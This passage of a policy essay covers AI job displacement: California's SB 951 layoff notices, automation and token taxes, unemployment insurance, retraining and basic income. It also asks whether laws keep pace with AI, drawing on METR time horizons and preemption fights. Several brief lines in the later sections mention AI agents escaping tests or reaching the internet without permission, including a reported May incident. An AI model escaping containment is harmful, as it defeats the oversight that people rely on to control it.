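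The six bills also leave gaps. GovAI recommends better measurement, stronger unemployment insurance, policies that expand as AI's effects grow, and plans for a drastic change in the labour market. It warns that Congress could waste money by overreacting or leave workers without help by preparing too little. Better measurement would reduce both risks if the data were accurate.

### When AI is one of several causes

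Even an honest employer may not know how many layoffs to attribute to AI. Suppose a company loses a large customer, has to cut 60 jobs, and chooses 60 clerks because new AI software can do their work. One manager could reasonably report 60 layoffs due to AI, and another could report none because the lost customer forced the cuts.

Companies may also lay off workers to pay for AI. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis describes Oracle's decision to lay off about 30,000 people in March 2026 to help pay for AI infrastructure. AI is a cause of such layoffs, but SB 951 covers only technology "replacing or automating employment positions". A company that laid off its marketing staff to buy chips would not have to mention AI if people still did the marketing.

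States could get more consistent answers by asking about facts instead of causes. Each employer filing a notice could list the main tasks of the jobs it is cutting and say who or what will do them in six months. In the example, both managers would answer "software". SB 951 already requires part of this information, but only from employers that have decided automation was a substantial cause.

### Reasons to admit or deny AI's role

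Employers may explain layoffs differently to different audiences. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, cited by the privacy committee, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". That may be why employers cite AI for so many of the job cuts they announce but for none in their New York notices. Investors may reward a company for automating, but the company has no such incentive to cite AI on a state form.

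Employers have more reason to deny that AI caused a layoff if admitting it brings extra duties. Under the March version of SB 951, the Fresno insurer would have had to keep 40 clerks on the payroll for 90 days, at a cost of about $590,000 if they earned $60,000 each. It would have got some work in return, but it could have avoided the duty by calling the layoffs a restructuring. The law Newsom signed gives employers much less reason to lie, because they owe workers the same notice whatever the cause. Removing the protections probably made the data more accurate, although workers would rather have had them.

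Officials could also check employers' notices against their public statements. Earlier versions of SB 951 would have let anyone report a company for failing to give notice if they had evidence such as executives' public statements or securities filings. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, publicly linked a 40% cut in its workforce to AI tools. A company would find it hard to leave AI out of its notice after such a statement if officials compared the two. Employers feared that the provision would invite claims based on speculative news stories, but the state could avoid that by making the comparison itself.

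### Jobs lost through attrition

WARN notices don't cover jobs that disappear when employees leave and aren't replaced. If a company has 1,000 employees, loses 10% of them each year and replaces nobody, it will have 729 after three years. It will have eliminated 271 jobs without laying anyone off, so no WARN law applies.

SB 951 would have covered only some of these cases, because it required a hiring notice only when an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation. A company that cut its hiring from twenty clerks a year to two would not have had to file one. An early draft also covered reductions in hiring, but Reyes removed that provision in the spring. The firms in the study of GitHub's coding assistant reduced their technical hiring without stopping it, so most of them would probably not have had to file a notice.

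Requiring notice of every reduction would create problems, because companies change their hiring plans constantly and a small firm that decided not to replace its only bookkeeper might have to file. The Assembly labour committee's staff recommended setting a minimum number of posts for the notice requirement. New York's annual report handles this better, because most small businesses are exempt and the others report a yearly total.

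### Data that does not depend on employers' explanations

Governments can learn a good deal about AI's effect on jobs from unemployment-insurance data, which employers cannot distort by changing the reason they give for job cuts. In May 2026, Newsom ordered the Employment Development Department to use this data to build a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment. A new state tracker compares unemployment claims across occupations. KQED reports that it shows no statewide surge in claims from workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, although claims have risen among some college-educated workers.

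Unemployment claims data miss people who never got a first job, since they usually don't qualify for benefits. Payroll records would show them indirectly, through a drop in the number of young workers in an occupation. The best payroll evidence so far comes from a private company whose clients are not representative of all employers. A state could produce better evidence from its own records.

With such records, officials could see within months that Fresno's insurers had stopped hiring clerks. They could then move training places to other occupations or give unemployed clerks more time to find work, without first settling whether AI was the cause. The records would also show if the problem was small, which could save the state from paying for a large programme that few people needed. California employers already report each worker's wages to the state every quarter, so the main change would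 be to add a job title to that report.

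## Taxes on automation, unemployment insurance and retraining

A layoff notice gives a worker time to prepare but no money. Congress could tax software that replaces workers, which might save some jobs and raise money to help people who lose theirs. It could also make unemployment benefits last longer, pay for retraining or send people cash, with or without a tax on AI.

### How taxes can cause wasteful automation

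American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, so a worker who earns $60,000 a year costs $64,590 before benefits such as health insurance. Suppose software that does the same job costs $62,000 a year and carries no similar tax. The employer saves $2,590 by buying it, even though the software uses $2,000 more in resources than the worker did. The saving comes entirely from avoiding the $4,590 payroll tax.

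A 5% tax would raise the price of the software to $65,100, making the worker $510 cheaper, so the employer would keep her. But the right tax depends on the price of the software, as the table shows.

| Software price | Cheaper before any tax | Employer's choice with no tax | With a 5% tax | With a 20% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | Software | Software | Software | Worker |
| $61,000 | Worker | Software | Software | Worker |
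| $62,000 | Worker | Software | Worker | Worker |

The 5% tax still allows one wasteful purchase, and the 20% tax prevents a useful one. A tax of 7.65%, the same rate as the payroll tax, would lead to the right decision in all three cases. So would abolishing the payroll tax and raising the money some other way.

The example assumes that the worker's time is really worth $60,000. If she would otherwise spend a year unemployed, society gives up much less than that by keeping her in the job, so it might be worth delaying even the $55,000 software.

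### How large the gap is

In a 2020 study, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. They put the rate on software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax law. Their labour figure is much higher than the 7.65% payroll tax rate because it includes income tax.

The tax rate on equipment is low partly because companies can often deduct the full price in the year they buy it, a rule Congress made permanent for most equipment in 2025. Companies also deduct wages immediately, so corporate tax treats workers and machines about equally when equipment is fully deducted. But labour is also subject to payroll and income taxes, which have no equivalent for machines.

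In their model, the best tax rates are about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and moving to them would raise employment by about 4%. If Congress could not change those rates, an automation tax of about 10% would raise employment by 1.14%, or roughly 1.8 million jobs in a workforce of 160 million. They therefore treat an automation tax as a second choice, after lower taxes on labour. Their estimate may also overstate the gap between taxes on labour and capital, because part of the payroll tax buys workers a larger pension later, which offsets some of the tax for those who value it.

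### The economic case for and against

Many economists oppose taxing machines because of a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. Under their assumptions, a government should not tax what businesses use to produce goods and services. It should let businesses produce as cheaply as possible, then tax what people earn or buy and share out the gains. But the result assumes that the government can set any tax it likes, and no real government can charge claims clerks a lower income tax than lawyers on the same pay.

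*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, examines what happens without that power. In their model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make everyone else more productive. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups at a lower economic cost than income tax alone. The best rate in the model is 5.1% in the first decade, 2.2% in the second and 0.6% in the third. It then falls to zero, because the routine workers who were too old to switch have retired and younger people have chosen other occupations.

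That last step is doubtful for AI. Young people seem to be the ones struggling now, and someone who trains for a non-routine job such as programming may find that AI can do that too. This weakens the argument for ending the tax after thirty years, and also the argument for having it at all, since narrowing the gap between routine and non-routine workers achieves little if AI replaces both.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used fewer assumptions to derive a formula for the best tax on robots, which depends on how much robots change wages at each level of pay. They applied it to estimates of how industrial robots had affected American workers and got a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They also found that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. This is because the formula depends on how much one fewer robot would change wages, which can be small even when all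 the robots together have done a lot of harm.

Even a 3.7% tax would raise the cost of the $62,000 system to only $64,294, so the employer would still buy it. Both papers support a small tax, mainly to redistribute income, but neither supports one high enough to stop most automation. Their estimates are based on factory robots, and nobody has comparable estimates for AI.

### Taxes when wages shrink

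Individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. If AI replaced a large share of human labour, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed help.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments could at first address this problem by relying more on consumption taxes, because people would still buy things even if they lived on investments or public payments. That would stop working if AI systems eventually did most of the production and used most of the output themselves, for example to build more chips. Human spending would then be a small part of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly.

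Korinek and Lockwood compare that tax to harvesting fish, because a government that takes too much now leaves less to grow. If the AI sector grows by 20% a year, taking out $10 billion today means about $62 billion less in ten years. A patient government would therefore tax lightly at first. But a worker who has already lost her income can't wait ten years, so the best rate depends partly on whether she has other support in the meantime.

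### Taxes on AI use

Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. It would make large AI companies pay the larger of two taxes, one on their revenue from AI and one on the value of their tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The rates would start at 3% of revenue and 2% of token value and rise once unemployment exceeded 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). For example, a company that sold $10 billion of AI services but processed tokens worth $16 billion, because it also had many free users, would owe $320 million on the tokens instead of $300 million on the revenue.

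In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using two measures stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. He also pointed out in The American Prospect that companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. That makes the number of tokens easy to check, but the tax applies to their value. If competition halves the price of tokens, the tax on each replaced job also halves.

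At the starting rate, the tax would not save the job in the worked example. Even if the employer spent the whole $62,000 on AI services and the supplier passed on the full 3%, the system would cost $63,860, still less than the worker. The rate would have to exceed about 4.2% before the employer kept the worker.

The tax would therefore mainly raise money at first, which would go to a Work Protection Administration to fund jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says up to 20% of the fund could go to training each year. If AI companies sold $200 billion of services, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough to pay 100,000 people $60,000 each. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), published by Rep. Casar's office, computer scientist Serena Booth argues that the tax would raise little if predictions of mass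 job loss turn out to be wrong. This is useful because nobody knows how many jobs will be lost.

Economists object that taxing AI use is less efficient than taxing profits, because a profit tax lets companies choose the cheapest way of working. Casar replies that revenue from an AI tax would grow along with AI's effect on jobs. He has a point, since an AI company that is losing money may pay almost no profit tax however many workers its product replaces. But his tax would fall as heavily on a nurse who uses a chatbot to write up her notes as on an insurer that replaces clerks with one.

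### Defining the tax and keeping it from moving abroad

A robot tax needs a definition of a robot, which is hard to write because dishwashers and spreadsheets also replace labour. South Korea's 2017 measure, often called the first robot tax, reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Reducing a tax break is easier than taxing robots directly, because companies claiming the break already have to list what they bought. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy similarly recommends changing US rules on deducting equipment to put automation on "a roughly neutral footing relative to labor", as quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

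Casar's bill runs into the definition problem with open-weight models, which have no seller to tax once someone has downloaded them. A company that runs one would pay the tax itself, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. Tax inspectors would have to decide whether AI had caused a job loss. Employers already struggle to answer that question on layoff notices, and the tax would give them a financial reason to say no.

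Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, would instead tax data centres, which are much easier to identify than job-replacing algorithms. His draft would impose an excise tax on operators of data centres, including those in space, and remove tax breaks such as the immediate deduction for equipment. The tax is aimed at the largest cloud companies, and smaller operators would not pay it on assets built before 2024, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026).

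An operator could more realistically avoid the tax by building in Canada than in space, and could serve American customers from there over the internet. Wyden argued in a white paper published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that construction would continue despite the tax. That is probably true if the tax is low, but less likely if it is high. Congress could reduce the problem by taxing AI services sold to American customers wherever the computers are, much as European countries charge VAT on foreign software. It could still be hard to collect the tax from foreign companies with no American office.

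Other proposals differ mainly in what they tax. Senator Elizabeth Warren has suggested a tax based partly on data centres' energy use. Senator Brian Schatz's plan, described in Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026), would tax AI companies' revenue and give states and cities federal money to hire people who have lost their jobs. Senator Mark Kelly would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

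### Public ownership

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would require AI companies to issue new shares to the Treasury until it owned half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so someone who had owned 10% of it would own 5%. The bill would cover any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large models or advanced robotics, which would include the main chipmakers. This is much broader than Osmonbekov's description of the bill as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

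The tax would give the public a share of the profits from replacing workers with AI. It would not make software more expensive or keep an employer from replacing a worker, because it does not depend on how much AI anyone uses. Companies would almost certainly challenge it in court as a seizure of property. The government would also become half-owner of companies it is supposed to regulate, and an official who delayed a dangerous model would reduce the fund's income. Sanders tries to address this conflict by having the commission that runs the fund pursue public safety and worker welfare as well as financial health.

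Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments and public services. A fund worth $1 trillion would provide $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. But payouts could not require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends, which fast-growing companies often don't pay.

### Wyden's unemployment insurance bill

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Gig workers and recent graduates usually get nothing because nobody has paid enough payroll tax on their behalf.

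The Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Wyden released as a draft on October 23, would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75% of a worker's earnings, up to a state maximum. That maximum could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If the $60,000 worker lost her job in a state where the average is $1,200 a week, 75% of her $1,154 weekly earnings would be $865, but the state could limit her to $800. Over 26 weeks she would get $20,800. Florida has long capped benefits at $275 a week, which comes to $3,300 over 12 weeks.

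Employers normally pay $42 a year per worker in federal unemployment tax, after a $378 credit that they get only if their state's programme meets federal conditions. Wyden would add his minimums to those conditions. Employers in a state that refused to adopt them could lose the credit and owe $420 per worker, an increase few governors would want to defend.

The draft would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, including gig workers (Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026)). Wyden built it on an earlier bill that set the allowance at $250 a week, generally for 26 weeks, and included people looking for their first job (Sen. Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025)). Covering first-time jobseekers matters more for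 AI job displacement than anything else in the package, because so much of the harm so far seems to fall on young people who haven't been hired.

Benefits would last longer when unemployment was high. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that the bill would double their duration to 52 weeks, and Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026) puts the trigger at an unemployment rate of 8.5%. The 2025 bill added 52 weeks to the regular 26, for a total of 78, and offered people displaced by AI up to 26 more weeks of "Transition Wages" while they retrained. If the new bill works the same way, support could last up to 104 weeks, which would explain why Roll Call describes it as lasting up to two years.

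None of this helps people who never apply, and Equitable Growth cites a 2022 government finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits, often because they were confused about the rules. The Trump administration has proposed stricter rules instead, which would make claimants search for more jobs each week (CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026)). Wyden's draft will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so he would have to introduce it again.

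### Whether a national trigger would notice

About 7.5 million more people would have to be out of work for unemployment to rise from October's 4.1% to 8.5%, as in a severe recession. AI could ruin several occupations without raising unemployment nearly that much.

Suppose an occupation employs 1.5 million people and AI eliminates half of the jobs within a year. Even if none of those 750,000 people found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise only to about 4.5%. That would set off neither of the 2025 bill's two more sensitive triggers, a rate of 5.5% or a rise of half a percentage point above the lowest level of the past year. The people affected would get their 26 weeks of benefits while competing for jobs with hundreds of thousands of others from the same occupation. Schatz's plan for an automatic government response, which needs unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters,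 would not take effect either, and neither would the rate increases in Casar's tax.

The 2025 bill also had state triggers, which would cover some of these cases. If 30,000 call-centre workers lost their jobs in a state with a labour force of 2 million, unemployment there would rise from 4.1% to 5.6%, and unemployed workers across the state could get 13 more weeks of benefits. If the same number lost their jobs in a state too large for the losses to activate the trigger, they would get no extra help.

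Transition Wages come closer to solving this because they depend on why a person lost the job instead of on the national rate. But someone has to decide whether AI caused the job loss. A simpler rule would extend benefits for anyone whose occupation had shrunk by, say, 10% in two years, whatever the cause. States could apply it if employers reported job titles along with wages.

### Retraining

Studies of retraining have found different results, largely because the programmes differ so much. The largest American trial began in 2011 and randomly assigned about 35,000 jobseekers at 28 local agencies to three levels of help. One group got only basic services, such as job listings, a second also got individual help from staff, and a third could get money for training as well. Individual help raised earnings, but the offer of training money had no detectable further effect over 30 months. Many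 people who weren't offered the money found training elsewhere, so the trial is better evidence about government funding than about training itself.

More selective programmes have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants, train them for a particular industry and help them find a job in it. Earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training, mostly because people moved into better-paid work. These programmes chose motivated applicants with low wages, so the results may not apply to a 50-year-old accountant. Some also trained people for jobs in computer support, which AI may now be able to do.

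Benjamin Hyman studied workers more like that accountant. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme, offered retraining and longer benefits to people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials who reviewed applications were more lenient than others, so similar workers got different answers more or less by chance. Using records on 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those whose groups were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The gain could fade faster for workers displaced by AI, which may change their next occupation sooner than trade did.

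Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a tax credit covering 30% of what companies spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would help people keep jobs that are changing but do little for those who have already lost theirs. Some of the money would also pay for training that companies would have bought anyway.

### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a person takes a job, which can discourage people from accepting lower pay. Wage insurance starts when they take the job and replaces part of the pay they lost. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over who took a new job paying less than $50,000. It covered half of the loss, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would have received $7,500 in the first year and the remaining $2,500 in the second.

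Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the age limit to compare people just above 50 with otherwise very similar people just below. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and over four years they earned about $18,000 more, a gain of 26%. They estimate that the programme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. An earlier Canadian trial found much smaller effects on employment, so the American result may be partly due to the kind of workers the programme covered. Even so, wage insurance is cheap enough to be worth offering to younger workers and to people who lose their jobs for reasons other than trade. Congress let the American programme stop accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

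### Cash payments

A basic income is a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. Finland tested one in 2017 and 2018 by giving 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept even if they found a job. In the second year, recipients worked about 78 days on average, compared with 73 for other unemployed people. The government had also tightened the rules for ordinary benefits that year, so it is unclear how much of the small difference the payments caused.

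The best American evidence on cash payments comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. It gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. The payments still left them about $10,000 a year better off, but did not help them into noticeably better jobs, as a retraining programme is meant to do.

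Neither trial shows what would happen if everyone expected the money for life. Alaska's yearly dividend from oil revenue, which was $1,702 in 2024, is permanent and goes to nearly every resident. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce employment overall, though part-time work increased. But the dividend is too small to live on, and a payment that replaced wages would probably have a larger effect.

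### If the jobs never come back

Most of these policies assume that there is another job to find.

| Policy | Some occupations disappear but others are hiring | Most paid work disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Help during the search | Run out, while payroll-tax revenue falls |
| Retraining | Helps if the new occupation lasts | Little use |
| Wage insurance | Helps people who take lower-paid work | Little use |
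| Public jobs | Help, but cost more than benefits | Help for as long as the government can pay |
| Cash payments | Help, but much of the money goes to people with jobs | Help for as long as the government can pay |

The evidence so far fits the middle column, which favours wage insurance, selective training and better coverage for people looking for a first job. Equitable Growth similarly concludes that unemployment insurance is worth improving but unsuited to a permanent change in the labour market.

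In the last column, the main issue is where the money comes from. Paying $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, well over half of what the federal government now collects in all taxes. To cover that, a fund like the one Sanders proposes, paying out 5% a year, would need to hold about $62 trillion, close to the total value of all companies on the American stock market in 2025. The fund could pay a basic income only if AI had made the owners of AI far richer than they are today. That is roughly what one would expect if AI replaced most paid work, and a government that already owned shares would not have to negotiate for them then.

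## Whether lawmaking can keep pace with AI

Legislators who regulate a technology early have to guess what it will do, but if they wait, so many people may come to depend on it that it becomes hard to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma applies to laws on loss of control as much as to laws on jobs.

AI can change while a law is being written. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and the EU then had to scramble to cover generative AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. A law can also arrive after the changes it addresses have become hard to reverse. For example, if an insurer replaced its claims clerks with AI three years ago, and the clerks have since found other jobs and nobody has trained new ones, a law requiring the insurer to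 use people again would be very expensive to obey. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to reverse.

### How far AI moves while a law is made

The research group METR measures how quickly AI is improving by tracking models' "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

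At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a delay of t months. California's layoff-notice law, SB 951, will have taken about 11 months from introduction to its start in January 2027, enough time for roughly three doublings, or an eightfold rise. The table applies the same formula to other legal periods, including a proposal by two members of Congress in June 2026 to ban some state AI rules for three years.

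| Legal period | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | 45 days | 1.3 times |
| Deadline for the FRONTIER Act's main federal rules | 180 days | 3 times |
| SB 951, from introduction to effect | 11 months | 8 times |
| EU postponement of its rules on hiring software | 16 months | 22 times |
| Proposed ban on some state AI rules | 3 years | 1,000 times |

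The last row is not a forecast, since the trend may not last for ten more doublings. Congress can also take much longer than California did. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The EU has postponed some of its AI rules. The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss. Companies were due to meet the duties for these uses in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July moved the deadline to December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. That is a fair reason, but workers will wait another 16 months for the protections. The EU did not postpone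 its duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and those duties relate more directly to loss of control.

### What the comparison leaves out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire with little background two hours, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

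Models do worse when a task requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rates the newest models' designs as borderline acceptable, up from clearly inadequate a year ago.

The gap is also wide for real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the extrapolation gave ten hours, OpenAI's figure would be about 18 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but that would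 have to explain a very large difference.

The doubling rate is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a different treatment of uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would mean that the length of tasks AI can complete grew between about 7 and 10.5 times during SB 951's 11 months. But an eightfold increase in task length does not mean an eightfold increase in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

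METR's trend is a better guide to what an escaped agent could do than to how many people will lose their jobs. Most clerks' work is messier than METR's tasks, and an employer still has to buy the software, connect it to its records and learn where it fails. An agent that breaks out of a test needs mainly programming and hacking skills, which METR measures, but the trend is little help in predicting whether an agent would try to escape.

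Many laws also don't need to change each time AI improves. A ban on breaking into computers still works when hackers get better tools, and SB 951 requires the same information from employers whether software can do an hour's work or a month's. The laws that become outdated fastest are those that use a number to stand in for a measure of danger, such as the 10^26 compute threshold.

### Laws that can change without a new vote

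Congress can let an agency fill in the details. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules on what safety plans must contain, how outside assessors get a licence, and which changes to a model or plan are large enough to trigger new duties. The under secretary could later revise these rules without a vote in Congress. But the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so voters would have little say over the person deciding how strict the law was. A later administration could also weaken the rules, which would attract much less attention than repealing the law.

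Adjustable thresholds raise a smaller version of the same problem. The under secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it, which at least prevents an official from extending the law to more companies. Congress could instead let the under secretary lower the threshold, with the change expiring after a year unless Congress approved it.

An automatic trigger works faster than either because nobody has to make a decision when the time comes. Representative Casar's AI tax would rise once unemployment passed 5%, even if Congress were deadlocked. But legislators would have to choose the measure years ahead, and the unemployment rate could fail to reflect the collapse of a whole occupation. For loss of control, Congress could require a company to stop a test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission. That rule would have applied to OpenAI in May, but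 it would also give companies a reason not to look hard for such agents.

Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a law after they have seen how it works. The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have ended its transparency and audit duties after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But opponents of a duty would then only have to block its renewal, which is easier than repealing it. Congress also misses renewal deadlines. It let legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks lapse from October to November 2025.

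An expiry date makes sense for an emergency order, because the government should have to justify continuing to restrict a company. It makes much less sense for incident reporting rules, since the danger is unlikely to end within three years.

### The fight over preemption

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want to limit what states can do about AI. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barring states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

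An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has not passed a general AI statute. The money may influence states sooner than the lawsuits do.

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan made the next attempt, a bipartisan proposal for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper thinks this could have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive. The clause was meant to give companies certainty, but this disagreement suggests it might first have caused years of litigation. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called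 preempting state laws a "non-starter", and the leaders of two unions gave the bill "a hard no". Charlie Bullock of LawAI considered the bill the best federal framework so far but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. SB 951 would probably survive because it regulates employers.

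In November, Trahan proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. If California cut its deadline for incident reports to 24 hours, which is stricter than the federal 72 hours, the July version could block the change but the November version would allow it. A harder case would be a state law requiring companies to publish test results that federal law lets them redact for security reasons. Publication would help independent researchers but might also help attackers, so a court would have to decide whether the state law was more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

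### One national rule or many state experiments

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". A model that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a hospital in Ohio, and Ohio's residents cannot vote for California's legislators. A federal agency could use classified intelligence and warn other countries, which a state office is poorly placed to do. It could also put the few available experts in one team instead of spreading them across fifty state teams.

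The financial argument for preemption is weaker than it first appears. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than nine-tenths of that, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so it depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law. Trahan's office lists just three state laws as close counterparts of the FRONTIER Act.

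States can reply that Congress is copying them. DLA Piper notes that the June draft drew heavily on California and New York law, and that Illinois was the only one of the three states to require outside audits. States have also learned from one another on jobs. New York used its layoff notices to ask employers about AI, but none admitted that it played a role. California then wrote clearer instructions for employers.

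Collingridge recommended a similar approach, in which many bodies make small decisions that are easy to reverse, so that they learn quickly from mistakes. This suits job displacement, where a badly worded form in one state does little harm, but it suits loss of control less well, because states cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out which safety law works best. They can still compare how many incidents companies report and how early.

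A federal minimum that lets states go further keeps most of these advantages, though companies would not get the uniform rules they want most. A federal maximum would be easier to defend if Congress had shown it could update one. AI is improving so quickly that three years is a long time to stop every state from fixing a rule that Congress got wrong.

### Expertise, lobbying and capture

Even an up-to-date law needs people who can enforce it. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that without federal staff "it's just words on paper". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about a federal proposal to require testing before release. If the government's evaluator missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so the rule's strength would depend on the evaluator's capacity.

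METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon tests on a single model. If five companies each released four models a year, one team could spend 40 weeks of the year on these tests alone. The tests also go out of date. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it had to add longer ones. The federal government would find it difficult to hire more testers because most of its salaries stop at about $200,000, and a frontier company can pay an experienced researcher several times that.

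Officials also lack information that companies already have. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave legislators to decide how urgently to act without seeing the best evidence. This problem is easier to solve than the part of Collingridge's dilemma that concerns facts nobody can know yet, because Congress could require companies to show such evidence to a regulator in confidence.

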